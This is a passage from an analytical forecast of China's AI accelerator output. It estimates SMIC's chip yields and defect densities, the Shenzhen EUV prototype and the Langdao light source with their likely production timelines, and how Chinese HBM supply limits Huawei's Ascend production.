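*The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026), the most informative account from that year, reports that only a fraction of the Ascend 950's dies and memory stacks meet the target specification, but it gives no percentage. Of the rest, some are defective and others are too slow or use too much power. Huawei therefore sorts both dies and memory stacks into grades and pairs weaker compute dies with weaker memory. Nvidia grades only the compute dies.

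| Reported yield | Chip and process | Original report | Are partly defective dies counted as good? | Implied defects per cm² at 665 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 20%, 2024 | Ascend 910B, N+2 | Chosun Biz | Unclear | 0.24 |
| 50%, September 2024 | Ascend 910B, N+2 | Several outlets, cited by Tsai and Li | Not stated | 0.10 |
| 20%, September 2024 | Ascend 910C, N+2 | Several outlets, cited by Tsai and Li | Not stated | 0.24 |
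| Nearly 40%, early 2025 | Ascend 910C, N+2 | Financial Times | Not stated | 0.14 |
| About 20%, late 2025 | Cambricon's largest dies, N+2 | Bloomberg | Apparently not | Die size unknown |
| About 30%, forecast | SMIC 5 nm | Korean press | Not stated | Die size unknown |

In 2020, soon after TSMC's N5 process entered production, AnandTech put its defect density at 0.10 to 0.11 defects per cm². The 50 per cent figure for the 910B would mean that SMIC had matched this density in 2024 without EUV. More likely, the figure includes dies with disabled cores.

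Patel and colleagues call SMIC's yields on large dies poor, but their forecast implies a moderate yield. They expected a single-digit percentage of SMIC's advanced capacity to be enough for more than a million Ascend dies. If they meant a year's output at 45,000 wafers a month, at least 23 per cent of 665 mm² dies would have to work. Given all this evidence, 0.26 defects per cm² is a reasonable central value for N+2 and a somewhat optimistic one for N+3.

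### From good dies to H100e per wafer

At 0.26 defects per cm², a wafer yields enough good dies for 25 Ascend 950s, or 12.6 H100e. If 80 per cent of the packages work, that falls to 20 chips, or about 10 H100e, compared with 14.5 H100e under the placeholder yield of 50 per cent. Making a million H100e a year would therefore take about 8,200 wafers a month instead of 5,800. About two scanners could still process that many at the standard rate.

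This calculation assumes that every die with a defect is discarded, but Huawei doesn't discard them all. An accelerator consists largely of identical cores, so Huawei can disable a faulty core and still sell the chip. The 950 that Shan and Patel tested had 28 working cube cores, the units that multiply matrices, across its two dies. Other versions have different core counts.

A rough example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a 400 mm² die has 16 cores, which together take up 60 per cent of its area, and that Huawei accepts up to two faulty ones. A defect in the other 40 per cent still ruins the die. The simple model then gives:

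| Die | Share of all dies | Dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 cores work | 35% | 50 |
| One core disabled | 22% | 32 |
| Two cores disabled | 7% | 10 |
| Unusable | 36% | 51 |

Huawei could sell 92 dies instead of 50. With the missing cores deducted, the wafer would supply about 22 H100e before packaging losses, 76 per cent more than from perfect dies alone. The core count and the area share are assumptions, and dies that draw too much power would reduce the gain.

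Disabling cores can therefore raise output more than a new process would, but it also makes double counting easy. If a reported yield already includes dies with disabled cores, adding them again overstates output. Forecasters should then multiply the number of usable dies by the average chip's performance, not the best version's.

### When N+4 would beat N+3

A denser process fits more dies on a wafer and also improves yield, because a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect. In Ahmad and Wagner's sketch, N+4 would be about 22 per cent denser than N+3. If Huawei kept the 950's transistor count and the whole die shrank in proportion, its area would fall from 400 to 329 mm², and a wafer would hold 178 dies instead of 143. At the same defect density, 42 per cent of them would work, giving about 76 good dies per wafer instead of 50.

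N+4 would lose this advantage if it had many more defects. For a density ratio r, the break-even point is roughly:

D(N+4) ÷ D(N+3) = r × (1 + ln r ÷ (A × D(N+3)))

With r at 1.215 and A × D at 1.04, the ratio is 1.44. Fewer incomplete dies at the wafer's edge raise it to 1.47. N+4 therefore supplies more compute per wafer than N+3 as long as its defect density is less than about 45 per cent higher, which means below 0.38 if N+3's is 0.26.

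Extra exposures lower this break-even point if scanners become scarce enough to limit the number of wafers. With the four-mask method of quadruple patterning, the same scanners would process about 5 per cent fewer wafers on N+4, and the break-even point would fall to 40 per cent more defects. With the eight-mask method, they would process about 20 per cent fewer, and the break-even point would fall to 20 per cent more defects. If each exposure added the same number of defects, the eight-mask method would raise the defect density by 26 per cent. That is above the break-even point, so N+4 would supply slightly less compute than N+3 for the same scanner time.

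The margin is also narrower if Huawei keeps the die at 400 mm² and fills it with 22 per cent more transistors. The wafer then gains no dies, and N+4 breaks even at only 19 per cent more defects. Huawei has a reason to choose this option, because its roadmap calls for each generation to double the performance of the last. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 970, due in 2028, to be the first on N+4. A projection that gives this chip larger dies should use the 19 per cent threshold.

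### How fast yields could improve

Engineers reduce defects by examining failed dies and tracing the faults to particular machines or steps. Producing more wafers gives them more failures to study, so yield usually improves with cumulative production rather than with time alone.

SMIC has had a lot of practice making phone chips, which are useful for learning because enough of them work to sell even while defects are common. Huawei has shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*. If all these chips had the size and assumed yield of the Kirin 9020, they would have taken about 310,000 wafers, enough to make about three million H100e at 10 H100e per wafer.

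The 910C's yield reportedly rose from 20 to 40 per cent in a few months. If that rise reflects SMIC's dies at all, it would require defect density to fall by 43 per cent. Reaching Huawei's target of 60 per cent would require defect density to fall by a further 44 per cent. Each step tends to be harder than the last, because engineers fix the most common faults first.

One way to project N+3's yield is to assume that defect density falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If defect density is 0.26 per square centimetre at the end of 2026, after about a year of production, and output grows by a third each year, cumulative production would double about 2.7 times by the end of 2029. If each doubling cut defect density by 10 per cent, the yield of a 400 mm² die would rise from 35 to 46 per cent. At 25 per cent per doubling, it would reach 62 per cent. Both rates are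 assumptions, but they make 45 to 60 per cent a plausible range for 2029, not counting dies with disabled cores.

This learning also makes it harder for N+4, which would start with a new set of faults, to improve on N+3. If N+3 lost 15 per cent of its defects with each doubling, it would have 0.17 defects per cm² by the end of 2029 and yield 73 good dies per wafer. N+4 would need about 0.27 or lower to match that. If it began at 0.26, it would barely improve output in its first year, even though its defect density would be well below N+3's at the same age. N+4 therefore probably matters more for 2030 than for 2029.

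Poor maintenance can also lower yields. Tom's Hardware, citing Chosun Biz, reports that SMIC lacked spare parts and maintenance engineers, which led to more frequent equipment failures and more defective chips. If poor maintenance raised defect density by 30 per cent, the yield of a 400 mm² die would drop from 35 to 26 per cent, and SMIC would lose more than a quarter of its good dies. A ban on servicing could therefore reduce accelerator output well before China ran short of machines.

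### What outsiders can observe

Chip prices are a weak sign of yield. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT, the version with HBM. If a wafer cost an illustrative $15,000, the logic in each 950 would cost about $600 at a yield of 35 per cent and $1,750 at 12 per cent. Scarce memory or strong demand could easily hide this difference in the chip's price. For the same reason, the news that the 910C had become profitable at a 40 per cent yield is not strong evidence of its actual yield.

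Disabled cores are a better indicator of yield. If versions with most of their cores enabled became common and those with fewer disappeared, SMIC would probably be making dies with fewer defects. But a company may also disable working cores to offer a cheaper product, and Shan and Patel think some of the versions of the 950 they found were simulated or only for testing. The number of versions alone is weak evidence, since the 910B also came in at least four. Sales figures for each version would be more useful.

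The evidence from delivery dates is mixed. Tom's Hardware listed the 950PR, the version without HBM, for the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI reports that it was in mass production by then. In September 2026, *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Huawei had brought its next chips forward by several quarters. That suggests Huawei is confident in N+3, though a finished design does not guarantee a good yield. The faster schedule does not extend to the chips that matter most for this projection, the 970 and 980, which are still due in 2028 and 2029 according to *Чип Huawei Ascend 960 создали с опережением графика, он вдвое быстрее предшественника* (Jin, 2026). TrendForce, however, reported that mass production of Cambricon's Siyuan 690 might slip to the second half of 2026.

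The best evidence may come from measuring the dies in the Ascend 960. Huawei says the chip will be twice as fast as the 950, and Epoch AI expects both to use the same N+3 process, so most of the gain has to come from more silicon. If a teardown finds four dies of about 400 mm², Huawei probably still needs small dies to get an acceptable yield. Two dies of about 800 mm² would suggest a much cleaner process, because defect density would have to fall below about 0.12 for dies that large to supply as much compute per wafer as the smaller ones do today.

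## Judging reports of a Chinese EUV machine

All the estimates so far assume that SMIC prints without EUV through 2030. With an EUV scanner, it could print N+3's four finest wiring layers in four exposures instead of 13, and the shorter process would probably cause fewer defects. China already has at least one EUV prototype. Its effect on output in 2029 and 2030 depends on how soon China can turn it into a machine that runs day and night in a factory.

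### How an EUV scanner works

ASML fires a carbon dioxide laser at microscopic tin droplets in a vacuum chamber, turning them into plasma that gives off EUV light (van Gerven, *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*, 2026). The laser hits about 50,000 droplets a second. A curved mirror called the collector focuses the light into the scanner. Source power normally means the power that enters the scanner at this point, and it largely determines how many wafers the machine can expose per hour.

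Some of the tin lands on the collector and dulls it. According to TMTPost's *厚度决定速度*, factories have to replace collectors regularly, and a more powerful source wears them out faster.

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the light has to travel through a vacuum and be focused with mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, but even a very good one reflects only about 70 per cent of the light. The light bounces off about eleven surfaces, including the mask, so only about 2 per cent (0.7¹¹) reaches the wafer. If each surface reflected 65 per cent instead, less than 1 per cent would reach the wafer, and the machine would need more than twice the source power to work at the same speed.

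The mask is also a mirror, and its circuit pattern is made of material that absorbs EUV. During an exposure, one stage moves the mask through the light while another moves the wafer in step with it. Any mismatch between the two movements blurs or shifts the pattern.

The mirrors are probably the hardest part to copy. *ASML’s Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) compares their smoothness to that of a surface the size of Germany with no bump higher than a tenth of a millimetre. Even ASML has only one supplier for some of them, the German company Zeiss. The drive laser is another obstacle. TMTPost reports that the one ASML buys from the German company Trumpf weighs more than 17 tonnes.

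Gilli and colleagues think it is even harder to make the parts work together. The laser gives off heat and the mask stage causes vibration, but the mirrors next to them tolerate almost no heat or vibration. ASML and about 5,000 suppliers learned to manage these effects over decades of failures and repairs, and much of that knowledge exists only in the heads of thousands of engineers. A competitor that takes a machine apart therefore learns more about its components than about how to keep it running.

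A working scanner also needs special supplies and equipment. A few Japanese companies make most EUV photoresist, and Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that apply and develop it. Two or three companies make the mask blanks, and Lasertec has a near-monopoly on the tools that inspect them with EUV light. The AI Futures Project notes that Chinese firms have barely begun research on EUV resists and hold less than 1 per cent of the market even for older DUV resists.

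### From first light to volume production

After a machine generates EUV light, it still has to print a pattern on a wafer and help make a working chip. Its overlay and uptime then have to stay good for months, its maker has to build several machines that perform alike, and a chipmaker has to get enough good dies from them to justify using them. ASML's plan for its first pre-production machine, which Stoeldraijer (2009) presented at an industry symposium, followed a similar order. The engineers would first get the light right, then add wafer and mask handling, and then work on imaging, overlay and reliability.

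Accounts differ on when ASML had its first EUV prototype. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) dates the first working one to 2001. According to ASML's *Making EUV*, the company assigned a small team to build a prototype in 2001, and the team succeeded in 2006. The later date is a better basis for comparison because the two demonstration machines ASML shipped that year had already met targets for imaging and overlay, according to ASML (2006).

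| Stage | ASML's date | Years after the demonstration machines |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration machines reach two research institutes | 2006 | 0 |
| First full-field test chips | 2008 | 2 |
| First pre-production machine (NXE:3100) | 2010 | 4 |
| 250 W source and first volume-production machine (NXE:3400B) | 2017 | 11 |
| First commercial processes, at Samsung and TSMC | 2018–2019 | 12–13 |
| Commercial 5 nm production at TSMC | 2020 | 14 |

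ASML took two years to go from demonstration machines to test chips, then another ten to reach commercial production. Much of the delay came from the light source. In 2009, according to Silicon Semiconductor, ASML's supplier Cymer announced a source power of 75 W and expected 100 W within the quarter, enough for 60 wafers an hour. By 2016, ASML had reached only 125 W and 85 wafers an hour.

Chipmakers wanted 125 wafers an hour, which required a 250 W EUV source. ASML demonstrated that power in July 2017 (CDRinfo, *ASML Demonstrates a 250-watt EUV Source*, 2017). Michael Lercel, an ASML marketing director who had worked at Cymer, joked that the 250 W goal "was always next year".

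ASML also needed a lot of practice on real wafers. By mid-2017, before volume production began, its 14 development machines in the field had exposed more than a million wafers, according to *ASML Claims Major EUV Milestone*. More than half of those exposures came in the previous 12 months.

### The Shenzhen prototype

Reuters published the fullest public account of China's own machine in December 2025. Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. It generated EUV light but had not produced working chips. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware still described it as a prototype that had produced no chips.

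The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor. The Shenzhen team first tried to match the size of ASML's most advanced EUV machines, which are about as big as a school bus. When that failed, it built a machine many times larger to get more power. The sources described the result as crude but good enough for testing.

Former ASML engineers built the prototype by reverse-engineering the company's machines. Many were recently retired, Chinese-born specialists who worked under false names. Reuters found in government policy documents that China offered such experts signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). The recruits included Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light-source technology, whose team in Shanghai filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months.

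The parts came from older ASML machines and from ASML's suppliers through second-hand markets, and intermediary companies sometimes hid the buyer. One of the two people and another source said the prototype also contains export-restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. Canon told Reuters it was not aware of such reports, and Nikon declined to comment. About 100 recent graduates take apart and rebuild lithography components while cameras film their desks.

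The prototype lags behind ASML's machines mainly because the team has struggled to get mirrors like those from Zeiss. CIOMP, a research institute in Changchun, made the machine operational by working out how to feed the light into its optical system, but the optics still need a lot of refinement.

The Chinese government runs the project and wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Huawei coordinates a network of companies and research institutes with thousands of engineers.

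The Reuters account is credible, but it rests mainly on anonymous sources. A second person confirmed some details, such as the false identities. Huawei and the Chinese authorities did not respond to questions. Reuters gave no figures for source power, resolution or overlay, and did not report whether the machine had printed any patterns, even if not a working chip. The prototype may therefore be less advanced than ASML's demonstration machines of 2006.

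Later summaries have overstated the 2028 target. Reuters reported only a goal of making working chips with the prototype, but heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* describes a plan for Chinese chipmakers to produce semiconductors with EUV from 2028.

The salvaged parts helped get one machine working, but they may not be enough for ten. Chinese suppliers would have to make mirrors, lasers and stages to the same standard every time. In early 2026, leaders of China's chip industry wrote that the country had made breakthroughs in EUV lasers, stages and optics but still had to integrate them by 2030, according to a news report reposted on SemiWiki. These leaders have little reason to exaggerate that problem, and they agree with Gilli and colleagues that integration is the difficult part.

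In mid-2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML he was concerned that one of its EUV scanners had reached China. ASML says it knows the location of all 340 EUV machines it has made, including 26 decommissioned ones, and that none is in China. According to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?*, many industry experts think it highly unlikely that a whole machine reached China, though some believe components could have. The US government has published no evidence, so the allegation does not yet justify changing the projection.

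### Langdao's light source

In autumn 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, displayed an EUV light source at an industrial fair. The company was founded in 2024 and came out of a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. Langdao uses the same basic method as ASML. It lists an output of more than 15 W from a 1,000 W drive laser and over 100 hours of continuous operation.

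Exhibition staff said 90 per cent of the components were domestic and told the newspaper Jiefang Daily that mass production was three to five years away, or 2029 to 2031. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) notes that this estimate covers the light source, not a complete scanner.

ASML's current sources deliver 600 W, and the company has shown 1,000 W in tests, according to TrendForce. Langdao reports 15 W but does not state where it measured this, so the actual gap with ASML's 600 W is probably larger. HardverFokusz's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) reports that Langdao's source converts more than 2 per cent of the laser's energy into EUV light. At 2 per cent, a 1,000 W laser produces 20 W at the plasma. For 15 W to enter a scanner, the collector would have to catch all of that light and reflect three-quarters of it, which is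 more than such mirrors can do. Unless the conversion rate is well above 2 per cent, Langdao must have measured the light before most of the losses.

ASML's progress gives a rough idea of what such a source could do. When the company doubled source power from 125 to 250 W, the time per wafer fell from about 42 to 29 seconds. If exposure time halves when power doubles, about 15 seconds of each went on handling the wafer:

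Seconds per wafer = 15 + 3,400 ÷ source power in watts

A scanner as good as ASML's that received the full 15 W would expose about 15 wafers an hour. With only 40 per cent of that light, it would expose about six. Both figures assume the fairly low dose of light used in ASML's tests, and very fine patterns often need more.

Langdao is developing a more powerful source. HardverFokusz reports that the source has passed the proof-of-principle stage. At 2 per cent conversion, producing even 250 W at the plasma would require a 12.5 kW laser. The source would also have to keep its collector clean for far longer than 100 hours.

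The display is still evidence of progress. According to TMTPost, this is the first time a Chinese developer has combined the laser, tin droplets, collector, vacuum and control systems in one source, and the source can support exposure tests. The Shenzhen team must have combined similar parts earlier, but in secret and with foreign components. If Langdao's 90 per cent figure is accurate, Chinese suppliers can now make most parts of a weak source.

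### Other ways of making the light

Lin Nan's team in Shanghai is working on a source that hits the tin with a solid-state laser, which can be more compact than a carbon dioxide laser. Tom's Hardware puts the source's conversion efficiency at 3.42 per cent, while a commercial source needs about 5.5 per cent.

In a discharge source, a laser vaporises tin between two electrodes, and a high-voltage current turns the vapour into plasma. This avoids the need for a very large drive laser, but the electrodes wear out and shed debris. Tom's Hardware reports that a group in Harbin has reached about 100 W. If all of that power reached a scanner as good as ASML's, the scanner could expose about 73 wafers an hour, so the source would be powerful enough for early production. The mirrors, contamination and reliability would then matter more than power.

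*China Develops Domestic EUV Tool, ASML Monopoly in Trouble* (AleksandarK, March 2025) described a discharge-based scanner being tested at a Huawei site in Dongguan, with trial production due in the third quarter of 2025 and mass production in 2026. A Reuters report from December 2025 makes this schedule very doubtful.

A particle accelerator could supply far more light, perhaps to several scanners at once. Researchers at Tsinghua University are working on steady-state microbunching, which packs electrons into tiny, regular bunches so that they emit light together. The AI Futures Project reports that they have apparently received funding for a test site in Xiongan, near Beijing. Some reports also linked the High Energy Photon Source, a large research accelerator, to chipmaking. Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider®*, considers this type of accelerator very useful for research but impractical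 for manufacturing.

An EUV machine needs smooth mirrors, clean masks and suitable resist whichever of these light sources it uses. Even if developers suddenly got a light source working, they would still have to finish most of the scanner.

### When volume production could begin

The AI Futures Project uses the same matching method for EUV as for immersion scanners. It matches the Shenzhen prototype of 2025 with ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008, which came 12 to 14 years before TSMC's commercial 5 nm production. The same gap after 2025 puts large-scale Chinese production in 2037 to 2039. A second method uses the 23 years between the start of organised EUV development in 1997 and TSMC's 5 nm production in 2020. This gives 2038 if China's effort started in 2015, or 2044 if it started in 2021.

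UBS reached a similar conclusion from patents on light sources and lasers. The Next Web reports that UBS places China about where ASML was in 2004, 15 years before ASML's customers began mass production, and expects no viable Chinese alternative within a decade. Patents could understate the progress of a secret project, which may avoid filing them, or overstate it, since a patent doesn't prove that a part works.

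*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes outside experts who doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. The Economist found that most industry experts think a fully functional one could take a decade, though they concede that China is moving faster than they expected.

More optimistic forecasts usually concern an earlier stage. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted "pre-commercial" Chinese EUV machines by 2030, but the AI Futures Project points out that this term could describe ASML's machines at any time from 2006 to 2019. TrendForce's *Korean Expert Predicts “Chinese ASML” by 2030* (2026) gives 2030 in its headline, but in the text the professor Kwon Seok-joon expects such a company within a decade.

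| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, according to Reuters | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project, according to Reuters | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| Patel, cited by the AI Futures Project | Pre-commercial machines | By 2030 |
| Langdao staff, according to EconoTimes | Mass production of a light source | 2029–2031 |
| UBS, according to The Next Web | Viable alternative to ASML's machine | After about 2036 |
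| AI Futures Project, matching machines | Large-scale 5 nm production | 2037–2039 |
| AI Futures Project, matching industries | Large-scale 5 nm production | 2038–2044 |

Most of these dates are compatible. If China repeated ASML's pace from 2025, it would make its first test chips in 2027, a year before the government's target, but would not reach commercial production until 2037 or 2038.

China could well be faster than ASML was. It knows that tin works, whereas ASML first spent time on xenon. It has former ASML staff, used parts, state funding and, according to the AI Futures Project, a record of hacking ASML. Chinese demand could exceed 100 machines a year, far more than ASML had in its early years of EUV sales. AI systems could also speed up simulation, software and the choice of experiments. The effect of AI is the hardest to quantify, because ASML's history has no equivalent. Jeff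 Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that a Chinese machine was technically feasible and only the timing was in doubt.

Other differences would tend to make China's progress slower. ASML bought lasers and mirrors from companies that already led the world in making them, and it tested its machines with TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Chinese suppliers and chipmakers have less experience, and export controls limit their access to the inspection and etching tools they need for testing. If yields are already low, engineers also find it harder to tell whether the scanner or another step caused a fault.

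To reach volume production in 2030, China would have to do in five years what took ASML 12 to 14. A follower with a known design might take half as long as ASML did, but that would still mean 2031 or 2032. The salvaged parts and unfinished optics suggest that even this is optimistic. The probability of volume production on Chinese EUV machines is perhaps around 5 per cent for 2030 and close to zero for 2029.

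These probabilities should not depend too heavily on ASML's dates. When reports of domestic DUV production appeared in July 2026, ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) contrasted them with the AI Futures Project's forecast for immersion scanners, published a month earlier. The forecast has not been disproved, but Chinese toolmakers had reached an intermediate stage sooner than many of its readers probably expected.

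### What ten machines would add

Suppose that China nevertheless had ten EUV machines in a factory, each exposing 30 wafers an hour with 50 per cent uptime. With ten EUV layers per wafer, they would process:

10 × 30 × 730 × 0.50 ÷ 10 = about 11,000 wafers per month

Each machine would need about 32 W of source power to process 30 wafers an hour with ASML-quality mirrors, which reflect 70 per cent of the light at each surface. If each surface reflected only 65 per cent, the machine would need about 73 W.

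The assumed rate is high for an early machine. ASML's 14 development machines exposed a little over 500,000 wafers in a year, or about 3,000 per machine per month, while each machine in this example would expose almost 11,000 per month. The table compares these rates with that of ASML's current model, assuming 75 per cent uptime.

| Ten machines | Wafers per month, ten EUV layers | Wafers per month, four EUV layers |
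|---|---|---|
| ASML's development machines, 2016–2017 | 3,000 | 7,400 |
| 30 wafers an hour, 50% uptime | 11,000 | 27,400 |
| ASML's current machines, 220 wafers an hour | 120,000 | 301,000 |

Even 11,000 wafers would be about 6 per cent of the 190,000 that SMIC could start each month by the end of 2030 if its recent expansion continued. If capacity stayed at 80,000 a month, the share would be 14 per cent.

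These wafers would probably not add to the total, because exposure capacity is unlikely to limit SMIC's output as long as ASML services its scanners. If ten EUV exposures replaced 34 immersion exposures on each wafer, the ten EUV machines would free up about 372,000 immersion exposures a month. Fewer than three ASML immersion scanners can make that many exposures at the standard rate.

EUV would help by making chips denser and improving yields. At about 10 H100e per wafer, the N+3 estimate, 11,000 wafers a month would supply 1.3 million H100e a year without EUV. If EUV eventually raised the compute from each wafer by half, the gain would be about 650,000 H100e a year. In the first year, the gain would probably be much smaller, or even negative, because a process with EUV layers would start with new faults, as N+4 would.

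A wafer can spend months in the factory, so machines that started production in mid-2030 would add almost nothing to that year's output. An early-EUV scenario for 2030 therefore requires ten working machines by about the end of 2029, only a year or so after the government's target date for the first working chip.

EUV would be more valuable if a servicing ban disabled much of China's immersion DUV fleet. It would not replace that fleet, because layers not patterned with EUV would still need DUV scanners.

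### Which announcements should change a projection

Many people who announce Chinese breakthroughs benefit from the publicity. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, told Jo that publicising prototypes can attract funding for state-backed projects. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University thinks the announcements may also be meant to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* advises caution because rumours of Chinese advances, including 5 nm capability, have circulated for years and proved false.

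The AI Futures Project recommends watching whether chipmakers use the machines on real wafers. The following news would justify a change:

| News | Change to the projection |
|---|---|
| A laboratory opens a chip on sale and finds layers that SMIC printed with EUV | Treat EUV as in production and estimate the number of machines |
| A chipmaker installs several machines and reports wafers exposed per month | Put those numbers into the calculation above, with a low first-year yield |
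| The prototype produces a working chip, with a stated yield and overlay | Move volume production forward by a year or two if this happens before 2028 |
| A source delivers 100 W or more into a scanner for several weeks | Raise the probability of volume production in the early 2030s |
| A chipmaker approves Chinese EUV mirrors, mask blanks or resist for production | Raise the probability that China can build machines in series |
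| Inspectors confirm that a complete ASML EUV machine is running in China | Add up to 12,000 wafers a month, but only for as long as it can run without ASML's engineers |

The following should leave output for 2029 and 2030 unchanged:

- a new record for source power without the measuring point or the running time;
- a patent, a laboratory's "first light" or the start of work on an accelerator;
- a planned date for trial production, such as the one for Dongguan;
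- a "5 nm" or "3 nm" label without measured dimensions;
- the delivery of a Chinese DUV scanner, which affects the count of immersion machines but not the date for EUV.

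## Checking whether memory or packaging limits output instead

Lithography can determine how much AI compute China produces after 2028 only if high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stops being the tightest limit and nothing else, such as packaging, takes its place. It must also be true that Huawei cannot get better chips without a denser process. Otherwise, Huawei could make up for SMIC's weaknesses by packaging or stacking the dies it already has.

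### How tight the memory limit is now

In 2025 Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could make over 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if it had HBM for every advanced logic die, but only about 300,000 without foreign HBM. They also noted that Beijing had asked Washington in trade talks to loosen controls on HBM but had not asked for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

Epoch AI reaches its estimate of 1.5 million Huawei accelerators in 2026 by adding up the sources of memory:

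| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory similar to LPDDR, the type used in phones | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM from CXMT and the smaller maker XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The stockpile will probably run out this year, and Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative. The 240,000 units that use Chinese memory are therefore the best starting point for projecting output of chips with HBM.

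That number depends mainly on how many wafers CXMT devotes to HBM. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate about 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI adjusts for growth during each year and for the five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing a chip, which together cut its 2026 estimate by three quarters. It then assumes that Huawei gets 75 per cent of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65 per cent in 2028, and all of XMC's, which it assumes is a tenth of CXMT's.

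A rough reconstruction gives almost the same result. If capacity grows evenly, chips finished in 2026 use about 106,000 CXMT wafers. Huawei's share of these plus XMC's output comes to about 90,000 wafers. Wang and colleagues estimate that 35 per cent of CXMT's HBM dies work and that 70 per cent of the stacks survive assembly. The die area of 140 mm² is an assumption.

| Step | Value | Result per HBM wafer |
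|---|---|---|
| Memory dies | 140 mm² each | 449 dies |
| Working dies | 35% | 157 dies |
| Stacks | 8 dies each | 19.6 stacks |
| Working stacks | 70% | 13.7 stacks |
| Ascend 950DTs | 4 stacks each | 3.4 chips |
| Finished packages | 80% | 2.75 chips |

If each HBM wafer supplies enough memory for 2.75 chips, 90,000 wafers would be enough for about 247,000 chips, or about 290,000 with a die area of 120 mm². An N+3 logic wafer supplies about 20 finished 950s, so at these yields China needs about seven HBM wafers for each logic wafer.

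### How quickly Chinese HBM could grow

Recent news suggests that even 240,000 may be too high for 2026. At the end of August, Reuters reported that CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, a more advanced generation, and planned to expand in 2027 (*China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*). In late October, CXMT was up to two months away from starting regular HBM3E production, and only 20 to 30 per cent of its chips worked, compared with about 70 per cent at the South Korean market leader, SK Hynix (Popa, 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*). In November, no Chinese company yet made HBM in volume (Downing, 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*). Huawei is shipping its own HBM but has not named the manufacturer.

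Stacking is the hardest step because dies crack, warp or bond badly, and one bad die can ruin a whole stack. Wang and colleagues expect lower yields for stacks of 12 dies than for stacks of eight. The larger version of the 950DT, which has 144 GB of memory instead of 96 GB, probably needs 12-die stacks.

CXMT also has a commercial reason to wait. Ordinary memory currently earns it higher margins than HBM, and a wafer yields more than three times as many bits of ordinary memory. The company's plan for spending the money from its stock market listing does not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues still forecast rapid growth because they expect the government to push CXMT towards HBM.

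China's memory capacity should keep growing after 2028. Epoch AI thinks CXMT could increase its HBM capacity tenfold between the end of 2026 and 2030, to about 300,000 wafers a month. Other companies are building memory factories too. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026* cites a forecast by the research firm Citrini that China's total capacity for DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM, will reach 1.41 million wafers a month by 2030.

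Making 1.41 million DRAM wafers a month would occupy about 155 scanners at the standard rate, using the 15 immersion exposures per wafer assumed earlier for CXMT. Adding 190,000 advanced logic wafers raises the total to about 204 scanners, or about 349 in the slow case. China has imported only about 300 since 2021, so if ASML stopped servicing the scanners, China could run short of memory again just as HBM yields were improving.

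### Why a smaller gap with Nvidia does not mean enough memory

Epoch AI also compares Huawei's output from Chinese HBM with Nvidia's output. It splits the gap into differences in usable HBM and in compute per gigabyte of HBM. Usable HBM depends on the number of memory wafers and the share that ends up in working chips.

| Nvidia's lead | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
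| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | almost 200 times | about 100 times |

Epoch AI assumes that HBM will limit Huawei's output through 2028. It estimates that Chinese HBM will be enough for about a million H100e in 2028. At 10 H100e per wafer, that many would require about 8,300 logic wafers a month, roughly a tenth of the capacity that Patel and colleagues expect SMIC to have by the end of 2027. Epoch AI also concludes that Huawei's main disadvantage is shifting from memory supply to chip performance, which fairly describes the gap with Nvidia but doesn't mean that SMIC's wafers will limit Huawei's output.

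Nvidia's ninefold lead in compute per gigabyte also depends on decisions Nvidia has yet to make. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's main chip of 2028, Rubin Ultra, will have 256 GB of memory, but reports have ranged from 192 GB to 1 TB. With 1 TB, the lead would shrink to a little over twofold, even if nothing changed in China. For projecting China's own output, the amount of memory available and the compute Huawei pairs with each gigabyte are more useful than either ratio.

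### Chips that need less HBM

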